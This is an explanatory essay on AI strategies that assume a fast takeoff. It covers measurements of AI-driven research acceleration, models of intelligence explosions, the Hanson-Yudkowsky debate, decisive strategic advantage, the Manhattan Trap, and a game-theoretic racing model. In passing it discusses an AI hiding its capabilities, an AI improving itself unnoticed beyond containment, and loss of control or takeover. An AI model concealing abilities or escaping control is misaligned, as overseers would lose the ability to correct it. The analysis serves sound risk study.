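# Hazards of AI strategies that expect a fast takeoff

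## What a fast takeoff is, and which strategies are built on expecting one

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable. The starting point is often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The end point is superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best people in almost every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. A fast takeoff, also called sharp, hard or sudden, lasts months or less, which is too short for institutions to respond in the usual way. A gradual takeoff takes years and has visible effects along the way.

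A fast-takeoff strategy is a plan whose main measures depend on expecting a fast takeoff. Some people in AI safety and national security plan this way. They reason that if the decisive period lasts only weeks, whoever handles it must have everything ready beforehand. This leads them to favour measures that would otherwise look extreme, such as secrecy about the best systems, one powerful project instead of many, influence exerted in private, and drastic action by a few people. Critics say the expectation serves as an excuse for these measures, and that acting on it feeds the racing and distrust that make AI dangerous. One way to recognise a fast-takeoff strategy is to ask which measures its author would drop if they expected takeoff to last six years.

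Takeoff speed is often confused with timelines, which are about how soon very capable AI arrives. Suppose that in one world AI reaches human level in January 2028 and superintelligence in January 2038. In another, it reaches human level only in September 2037 and superintelligence four months later, also in January 2038. The first world has short timelines and a gradual takeoff, so people have ten years to watch, test and legislate. The second has long timelines and a fast takeoff, so they have only four months. An argument that AGI will come by 2028 therefore doesn't, by itself, support a fast takeoff.

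Specialists have disagreed about this. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* is a standard statement of the gradual view, wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. When the two debated the essay in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the sudden view, objected that the impact might come sooner relative to superintelligence but would come later relative to today. Each is right on his own assumption. A gradual takeoff brings large effects earlier if the date of superintelligence is fixed, as it is in the example, and brings superintelligence later if the date of human-level AI is fixed.

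Christiano also proposed a test based on world output, which now doubles about every 25 years (just under 3% growth a year). He predicted a complete four-year interval in which output doubles (about 19% a year) before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling would come without the four-year doubling before it. Yudkowsky doubts that output is the right measure. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work, and a deceptive AI could hide what it can do, so growth might stay near 5% until the very end. His objection has some force as a warning about measurement, because we could not conclude from flat economic statistics that AI research was moving slowly.

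### Five kinds of plan

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of that debate, explains why speed matters. In a gradual takeoff, people can test systems slightly below human level and win government support, but ordinary political and economic competition decides most of the outcome and nobody has full control. In a fast takeoff, there is little warning and no room for trial and error, and the team with the first AI to take off controls the process. Five kinds of strategy assume a fast takeoff.

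In a secret lead strategy, a developer tries to get ahead and withholds its most capable models and methods so that rivals cannot copy them. It hopes to use the time gained for safety work when that work matters most.

A government might instead combine the leading efforts into a single national or allied project with state funding and security. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. That same year, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the free world must reach AGI first.

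A pivotal act is a single large act meant to remove the danger from AI, usually by stopping everyone else from building it. The actor would use a powerful but limited AI to do something no institution could do in time. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying the world's graphics processors, the chips AI runs on. He uses it more to show how large the act must be than to propose it.

Followers of the insider strategy seek safety through influence inside laboratories and governments instead of through public persuasion. They take jobs there, earn the trust of the few people who will make the decisions, and avoid public statements that would damage that trust. If the decisive period lasts weeks, a public campaign comes too late, and only people already inside can affect the outcome.

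Forcible prevention of rivals means using sabotage, cyberattacks, chip seizures or military strikes to stop others from building dangerous AI. A state might do this to protect its own lead or because it wants nobody to build such AI, and the target may not be able to tell which.

These plans can be combined, so a group may build a secret lead to prepare for a pivotal act, and a national project may need force to keep its rivals behind. Several of the plans also rely on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else.

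### How fast AI research is moving in December 2026

Most people who expect a fast takeoff think it will be driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Until recently this was speculation, but there are now measurements, and their results are mixed.

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It rates the difficulty of a set of mostly software tasks by how long skilled people take to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the horizon of the best models was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling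 about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year. Growth has sped up since early 2025, when METR first estimated a doubling roughly every seven months.

METR's estimate of the doubling time holds up better under checking than its estimates of individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human completion times, which METR had treated as exactly known. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found a different problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly get harder for AI as they get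 longer, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. This exaggerates progress in the older part of the curve more than in the recent part, since the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two harder trials from the same update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which makes training easier. Choosing a research direction is a different sort of work, and if that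 kind of judgement improves slowly, it could hold back everything else.

The developers' own figures bear more directly on self-improvement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, which is a reason for caution. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. A bigger gain would have to come from AI's help with the other 74%.

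AI progress does seem to have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the assessment concluded that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and that no bottleneck yet visible would stop further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also disclosed that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

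Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling in the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. She reasons that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute grows at its old pace and total progress still doubles, algorithmic progress must have more than doubled, to perhaps 2 to 3 times its old rate (exactly 3 if the two had contributed equally before). Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. In a simple model that weights these equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes still more labour, which brings her estimate to roughly tenfold.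 This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound, and the same reasoning shows how much extra labour each further doubling requires. The tenfold figure also depends on a weighting that she chose for simplicity and calls very uncertain.

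Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its model Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

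The two statements may be compatible, since they were made weeks apart and the company released several models in between. Recursive self-improvement is also a broad term. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies it to everything from people doing almost all the work with a little help from AI to AI doing all of it, and he includes loops that soon fizzle out. A company could meet that definition while its pace had barely changed. For the period it covers, the October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it rests on a measured index.

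Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports the sceptical case with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that, for tasks AI completes 80% of the time, the time horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a lag of about a year and a half, which would delay a takeoff without slowing it. But Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October, which would mean that AI's horizons in real work are growing more slowly than benchmarks project. Usage data may understate what AI can do, however, because people may give it short tasks that are easier to check.

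### Whether an explosion is possible

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky argues for a sudden jump by pointing to human evolution. The step from monkeys to chimpanzees roughly quadrupled the number of neurons and changed little, while a similar increase from chimpanzees to humans led to science and spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution was never selecting for technology, whereas AI companies constantly work on usefulness and will make any easy improvement as soon as they can. He also expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. The Anthropic findings fit this expectation, since a twofold speed-up looks very much like the mediocre stage, but they don't show how long that stage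 lasts. Although Christiano expects gradual progress, he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Economists' growth models make the disagreement more exact. Let $A$ stand for the capability of AI and suppose that it grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r.$$

Growth is exponential if $r$ is 1 and slower than exponential if $r$ is less than 1. If $r$ is greater than 1, the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In one widely used version, with the supply of computers held fixed, $r$ equals $1 + \lambda - \beta$, so $r$ is greater than 1 when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. Here $\lambda$ measures how much additional researchers contribute when they work in parallel and partly duplicate each other's work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

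In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the assumption of sustained growth. Rendall and colleagues, who worry about an intelligence explosion, call this perhaps one of the strongest arguments on the other side. Ideas get harder to find: keeping chip density doubling took about eighteen times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. A single step that AI cannot speed up, such as building a factory, can hold back a process even if every other step is fast. Growth also runs into physical limits. And exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess. Thorstad concludes that such a strong claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have given.

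The chess argument is weaker than it looks. Ord points out that players' ratings are logarithms of a more basic quantity, the odds of winning, so the same progress is linear in ratings but exponential in the odds. The points about ideas and bottlenecks are stronger, and Ord's analysis adds support to the one about bottlenecks.

Ord points out that self-improvement comes in rounds. An AI system takes time to help build its successor, which then starts on the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time. In a toy model from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined digital researchers whose work doubles computing speed in two years. Now twice as fast, they need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and after four years the speed is infinite. Ord proves that growth of this kind reaches a singularity only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely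 many of them add up to a finite total. If each round has some minimum length, however short, there is no singularity, no matter how much each one achieves. He thinks a minimum is very likely, since training a model or making a chip always takes some time. He sketches a plausible course in which growth speeds up while AI takes over the research, settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually flattens out.

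Thorstad could be right about the singularity and a fast takeoff could still happen. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the acceleration then stopped, a decade of progress would fit into each year. A transition that would have taken human researchers five years would then take six months, which is a fast takeoff without a singularity. If the speed-up at Anthropic went no further than the present doubling, the same transition would take two and a half years, which is still a gradual takeoff. The outcome therefore depends on whether the speed-up stalls near its present level or climbs to ten times or more, and that depends on how short the rounds can get and how soon the easy ideas run out.

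Nobody has measured either of those well. Ord suggests that governments require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would help. He also shows that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether an explosion is under way unless we already know the shape of the curve. So the premise of a fast-takeoff strategy is unsettled and may stay so until a takeoff is well advanced. Anyone judging such a plan should consider its effects if the takeoff is fast and if the plan goes ahead but the takeoff is gradual.

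## Listing what a plan infers from a fast takeoff

People who propose a fast-takeoff strategy usually state a premise (takeoff will be fast) and a measure (keep the work secret, put it all in one project, stop the rivals). They often skip the reasoning between the two, which is the part a reader most needs to test. Written out, it runs like this:

1. Takeoff is fast.
2. If takeoff is fast, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage.
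3. A leader with that advantage can control the AI it has built.
4. Outsiders, such as legislators, courts and other researchers, cannot correct the leader's mistakes in time.
5. So secrecy, concentration or force is the right response.

The conclusion is partly a judgement about values and about the alternatives, so no probability settles it. The steps before it are factual, and a reader can put a number on each. Suppose there is a 40% chance that takeoff is fast, a 50% chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage if it is, and a 50% chance that the leader can control its AI if both of those hold. The chance of all three is

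$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.10,$$

or 10%, before anyone has asked about outsiders. These numbers are invented, but the other 90% is worth splitting up as well. In 60% of cases takeoff is gradual. In 20% it is fast but nobody gets far enough ahead to dominate. In the last 10% the leader gets far enough ahead and then fails to control the AI that put it there. On these numbers, a leader who wins the race is as likely to lose control as to keep it.

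Each number must be conditional on the steps before it, which is easy to get wrong. For example, someone who thinks developers have an 80% chance of controlling superintelligence might use 80% as the third number and get 16%, even though that 80% probably averages over gradual takeoffs too. The third number should be the chance of control given a fast takeoff, which is presumably lower.

A product of 10% doesn't refute a plan. People insure against much less likely disasters, and a defender may be thinking mainly of a rival's victory, which needs only the steps about speed and advantage (20% here). But the low figure means that the plan's drawbacks in all the other cases count heavily. Plans also depend on different steps. Someone who wants to use force to stop every developer relies on the leader being unable to control its AI, while someone who takes a job inside a laboratory to gain influence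 relies mostly on outsiders being too slow.

### The exchange of 2008

The dispute over this chain goes back to late 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts. Yudkowsky had imagined a country with a one-day lead in running simulated human researchers on computer chips. If advanced nanotechnology already existed, he wrote, the researchers might run at a hundred thousand times human speed within an hour, and at a million times human speed an hour later.

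Hanson replied in "Total Tech Wars" that any new technology benefits some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a conflict, and any conflict as a total war. People who believe that the other side wants total victory, and that every gain for one side is a loss for the other, will conclude that they must never cooperate and must tolerate little dissent at home. Hanson called total war a self-fulfilling prophecy because it exists as soon as any substantial group believes in it. It doesn't require shooting, since the best strategy may be to grow quietly and turn the gains into military power at the end.

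He made an exception if there is enough evidence that powerful groups already see a technology as a total war, because others may then have to treat it as one too. But he warned against counting other people's discussion of the possibility as strong evidence, and against talking in ways that rivals could reasonably take as a sign of hostile intent. He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races, partly because they overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of being second.

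Yudkowsky preferred the term "winner-take-all", meaning that nearly all the value goes to whoever finishes first, and he denied that this implies combat. He distinguished three kinds of technology. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody dominates even if nobody shares discoveries. In the second, a leader who keeps its discoveries to itself pulls away through compound growth, but sharing prevents this. The third contains a cliff, where one further discovery gives its owner the option of taking over the world, however much everyone shared beforehand. Yudkowsky said Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy is possible only with the second kind, and he thought AI was the third kind.

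The next day, in a post called "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky argued that whether a technology is winner-take-all is a fact about the technology and implies no moral stance. A singleton is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It could be a tyrant, a world government, or a system that only an 80% majority can alter. Yudkowsky feared a future without a singleton, in which powerful agents use most of what they have to seize and defend resources. He asked Hanson what he would do if he came to believe in a winner-take-all technology. Hanson answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor answer because the obvious next thought should be how to avoid the war.

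In the comments under *Singletons Rule OK*, Hanson wrote that he had been expressing "mild horror at encouraging total war". Yudkowsky replied that nobody except Hanson had mentioned war. He compared Hanson to a libertarian who overhears socialists discussing the economy and accuses them of wanting babies to starve. The libertarian may be right about what socialism leads to, but the socialists don't believe it, and the useful discussion is about why the two sides expect different results.

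Yudkowsky was right that forecasting a single winner is different from calling for a fight. Hanson's more lasting point was that projects that say they intend their AI to take over the world could cause serious conflict, even if AI cannot in fact do so. This is true even if the planners are peaceful, because rivals respond to what they read. Some of what they can now read is openly martial. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the free world win the race to AGI, though it also warns that existential risks remain for any winner.

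The most useful part of the exchange for someone checking a plan is Hanson's short post "Stuck In Throat", which sets out Yudkowsky's reasoning step by step, much as the list above does. In this account, an AI improves itself unnoticed and goes from far below human ability to far above it in less than a week. Nobody can contain it after that, and its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it wants. So if nobody can stop all the other attempts, the only reasonable strategy is to be first with an AI whose aims are known and good. Hanson accepted that last step. He found the speed hardest to believe, because it required growth far faster than any earlier trend suggested, and because everything else depended on takeoff taking much less time than one team's lead over another.

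### How far ahead the leader would be

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) made the standard argument that a fast takeoff gives the leading project an advantage. He compares the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between a leading project and the next one. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. For takeoffs of intermediate length, either outcome is possible.

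Bostrom took the gaps from six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century. The runner-up was about 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. All these gaps are longer than a fast takeoff as he defines it, but his definition is narrow enough that a six-month takeoff would count as medium. A six-month takeoff would have ended before the runner-up began in three of the six cases. Six hand-picked cases can't support a precise figure, but they make the 50% in the worked example look reasonable for takeoffs lasting months and too low for takeoffs lasting days.

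Two projects can also be in takeoff at the same time and still differ greatly in ability. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts one year, with the leader six months ahead. Each AI takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than outside work does. It then takes three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader gets there in month 12, while the follower reaches the crossover only in month 15. Bostrom thinks this gap in ability would let the leader disable its competitors.

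Hanson was not persuaded by Bostrom's book. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he asked how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could innovate faster than everyone else combined. He argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, and that becoming much better at innovation would require improving thousands of software modules. Better software helps people write better software, but if it helps outsiders nearly as much as insiders, the project doesn't get ahead. If the project keeps its improvements to itself, it gives up the revenue it needs to grow. Hanson compared Bostrom's view to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines one blacksmith creating it alone.

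Christiano took a position between them in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's discussion of the chapter. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would give a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He pointed out that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also argued that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized than to seize the assets of others.

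These objections have weakened somewhat as AI projects have grown. Christiano's billion-dollar team would need a thousandfold gain to reach the scale that a project spending $100 billion a year would reach with a tenfold gain. Hanson's argument also assumes that developers sell their tools, and a developer that reserves its best model for its own researchers denies rivals much of the benefit. But Hanson's point about revenue still applies to that developer, as does Christiano's point about seizure.

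Bostrom also asks whether the holder of a decisive advantage would use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power. It could in theory have threatened to destroy every other country's nuclear programme, as Bertrand Russell and others urged, or have bargained for a world government with a monopoly on the bomb. Neither happened. A plan based on fear of what a rival would do with a decisive advantage therefore depends on one more inference, that the rival would use it, which has its own probability.

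### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a fast takeoff is a reason not to race to superintelligence at all, whereas defenders of a national race normally treat it as a reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race for the sake of argument and work out what else follows from them.

The argument that states will race to build superintelligence relies on two assumptions. One is that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, that state's military power must grow too quickly for other states to keep up or intervene, and by enough to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The other is that states are rational, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence would mean for them. A state that didn't understand this would have no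 reason to race.

The first danger is war. If China believes that an American project will make its nuclear deterrent useless, it has reason to attack the project before it finishes, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this. China might not realise what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. The project might stay secret, but data centres, energy use and supply chains are hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is so close that neither side has time for safety. Chinese spying wouldn't remove the danger either, because China would keep pace and erase the American lead if it succeeded, and would have more reason to attack if it failed.

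The weakest part of this argument is the step from fear to attack, since a state that strikes a nuclear power also risks its own survival. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this and cite a war game in which the states in second place regularly resorted to military conflict. But players in a game risk nothing, so their choices are weak evidence of what governments would do.

The second danger is loss of control. A system able to overpower every military on Earth would be the worst possible system to lose control of, and it would probably also be harder to control. To give a decisive advantage, it must outclass both existing weapons and the other leading AI systems of its day, which suggests that AI would be improving extremely fast at that point. Safety methods that worked on one system may fail on another that is orders of magnitude more capable, and there would be very little time to invent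 new ones. States racing each other would also be moving people and computers away from safety work.

In the worked example, a faster takeoff therefore makes the step about advantage more likely to hold and the step about control less likely. Suppose takeoff lasts only a few weeks, which raises the chance of a decisive advantage from 50% to 90% and lowers the chance of control from 50% to 20%. The chance of both, given a fast takeoff, drops from 25% to 18%. These numbers are invented too, and less extreme ones could give a different result. But a planner who raises the chance of advantage because takeoff is fast, and leaves the chance of control unchanged, is ignoring the effect of speed on control.

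The third danger remains even if the project succeeds and the system stays under control. The few people in charge of the system, whether in a company or in the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country that the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman add that a race forces the builders to work fast, in secret and without public input. They conclude that a race meant to protect liberal democracy could well end it.

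### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

A defender can accept all this and still say that racing is unavoidable. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a state might reason. Suppose the United States estimates a 10% chance that its own superintelligence escapes control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence. But the 20% can change, and if an agreement with inspections brought it below 10%, the same reasoning would favour holding back.

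Whether such an agreement can last depends on how each state ranks the four possible outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma the ranking, from best to worst, is

racing alone > both holding back > both racing > holding back alone.

Each side then does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma the top two change places:

both holding back > racing alone > both racing > holding back alone.

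Now a state that expects its rival to hold back wants to do the same. Mutual restraint is stable, and so is mutual racing, and which of them happens depends on what each side expects of the other. Katzke and Futerman think the three dangers put states in this second situation, because a state that wins the race alone still faces all of them. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| A state's own payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
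|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

The payoffs also show how much trust is necessary. Let $p$ be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth $10p$ on average, and racing is worth $2p + (1 - p)$, or $1 + p$. Holding back is better if

$$10p > 1 + p,$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above 1/9, or about 11%. So even a suspicious state would cooperate, which is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect. That conclusion depends heavily on the 10. If mutual restraint is worth only 3, the threshold rises to 50%, and at 2.1 it is about 91%. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states prefer restraint only mildly. Mutual restraint is indeed still stable in that case, but it would take nearly complete trust to get there.

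### What a defender of racing could give up

Since the argument starts from the racer's own assumptions, the natural reply is to drop one of them, and speed is an obvious candidate. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that a project could gain such an advantage in a gradual takeoff. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and offered an improved version. Katzke and Futerman think a slow route to dominance is possible but less likely, because the losing states would see the result coming and could intervene, and because gradual advances tend to spread across borders. A gradual takeoff does make loss of control less likely, but it also removes the reason for haste, so secrecy and emergency powers need some other justification.

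Dropping the assumption that the leader gains a decisive advantage weakens the plan more. A country may still want better AI than its rivals, as it wants better aircraft, but coming second would no longer threaten its survival. Katzke and Futerman do not object to pursuing a general technological lead, which they distinguish from racing to superintelligence.

A defender might say instead that control is easier than it looks. If so, winning alone becomes more attractive, perhaps enough to turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. But confidence in control would not reassure a rival, since an American superintelligence that obeys orders perfectly is exactly what China would fear. It also doesn't settle who gives the orders. Much the same applies if a defender admits that the state wants supremacy for its own sake. That state ranks racing alone first, but it can no longer describe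 its race as purely defensive.

The best reply is that the rival may not take the dangers of superintelligence seriously. Katzke and Futerman assume that states understand its military value, but their trust dilemma also requires states to take its dangers seriously, and being rational doesn't guarantee that. A perfectly rational government that puts the risk of losing control at 1%, and doesn't mind concentrated power at home, may well prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. It would then race whatever anyone else did, and an opponent that held back would get 0 instead of the 1 it would get by racing. The payoffs can't rule out such a rival, and whether one exists depends on the particular governments involved. But a government that sees the military value of superintelligence and dismisses the dangers also has every reason to sabotage or attack a competing project, so a planner who relies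 on this reply must still deal with the danger of war. Before racing, the planner could also try the less drastic option of persuading the rival that the dangers of superintelligence are real.

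## Calculating how much safety a winner-take-all race gives up

In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, a state either races or holds back. A developer that is already racing must also choose how careful to be. Much of the later work on this choice starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The model shows how much safety competitors give up when each acts sensibly in its own interest, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

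Suppose $n$ teams want to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, which stands for its talent, money and computers and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum $\mu$. Each team picks a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

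A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the team's enmity. At enmity 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum $\mu$ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. Full precautions always lower a team's score by one point. If $\mu$ is 1, the weakest possible team can tie with the strongest possible team by dropping every precaution while the other takes all of them. If $\mu$ is 10, skipping precautions hardly helps. Most of the cases below set $\mu$ to 1, which puts careful teams at a large disadvantage, so the high risks in these cases are useful for comparing one case with another, not as forecasts.

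### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Start with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. They are all in the same position, so they all choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. Now let one team shave its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ and losing to an equally careful rival is worth $(1-e)s$, so the difference is $es$, and the team gains $\varepsilon es/\mu$. But in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by $\varepsilon$, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop shaving when the gain equals the cost:

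$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, enmity 1 and weight 1, safety is 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams the risk is 80%, because a team with only one chance in five of winning loses little by making its victory more dangerous. With two teams at enmity 0.5 there is no risk at all, though that result sits right on the edge, and at enmity 0.6 the risk is already 17%.

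Skimping on precautions leaves the teams themselves worse off. At enmity 1, each of two teams can expect a payoff of 0.25 (a 50% chance of winning times a 50% chance that the AI works), compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions.

Suppose instead that each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. A team with capability $c$ beats its $n-1$ rivals if all of them are weaker, which has probability $(c/\mu)^{n-1}$. Balancing gain against cost as before gives

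$$es(n-1) = c\,(1 - s'),$$

where $s'$ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. A straight line solves this:

$$s = \frac{c}{e(n-1) + 1}.$$

For two teams at enmity 1, a team with capability $c$ chooses safety $c/2$. Even the strongest possible team therefore chooses a safety level of only 1/2, which is what every team chose in complete ignorance, and weaker teams choose less. The stronger team wins, and its capability, the higher of two random draws, averages 2/3. The winner's safety therefore averages 1/3, and the risk is 67%. The same steps give a risk of 83% for five teams at enmity 1 and 56% for two teams at enmity 0.5.

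When every team knows every capability, all that matters is the leader's advantage $\Delta$ over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can win only by dropping just below $s - \Delta$, so winning would be worth about that much to it. Staying behind is worth $(1-e)s$. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

$$(1-e)s \ge s - \Delta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

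The leader can maintain safety of at most $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead and $e$ is the enmity, so at enmity 1 its safety equals its lead. Two random draws differ by 1/3 on average and the top two of five by 1/6, so the risk is again 67% for two teams and 83% for five. For two teams at enmity 0.5, the risk is 42%.

The table collects these results and adds two cases with a different weight on capability.

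| Teams | Enmity | Capability weight | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team an extra reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a risk created by the spread of true information. They thought that real teams in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which route would work. That is much less true now that METR and others test the leading public models on the same tasks.

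In the last two columns, openness is sometimes safer than private knowledge and sometimes more dangerous. At enmity 0.5, a leader who can see that it is at least half a point ahead takes every precaution, which happens in a quarter of races. With private knowledge, even the strongest possible team reaches only two-thirds of full safety, because its rival could be right behind. When capability counts for more, as in the bottom row, private knowledge is safer. A dangerous win under private knowledge then requires both teams to be weak, while under openness the teams need only be close in capability, which happens more often.

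Extra teams can also lower the risk when knowledge is private and capability matters a lot. At enmity 0.5 and a capability weight of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. In the other two conditions, more teams never make the race safer.

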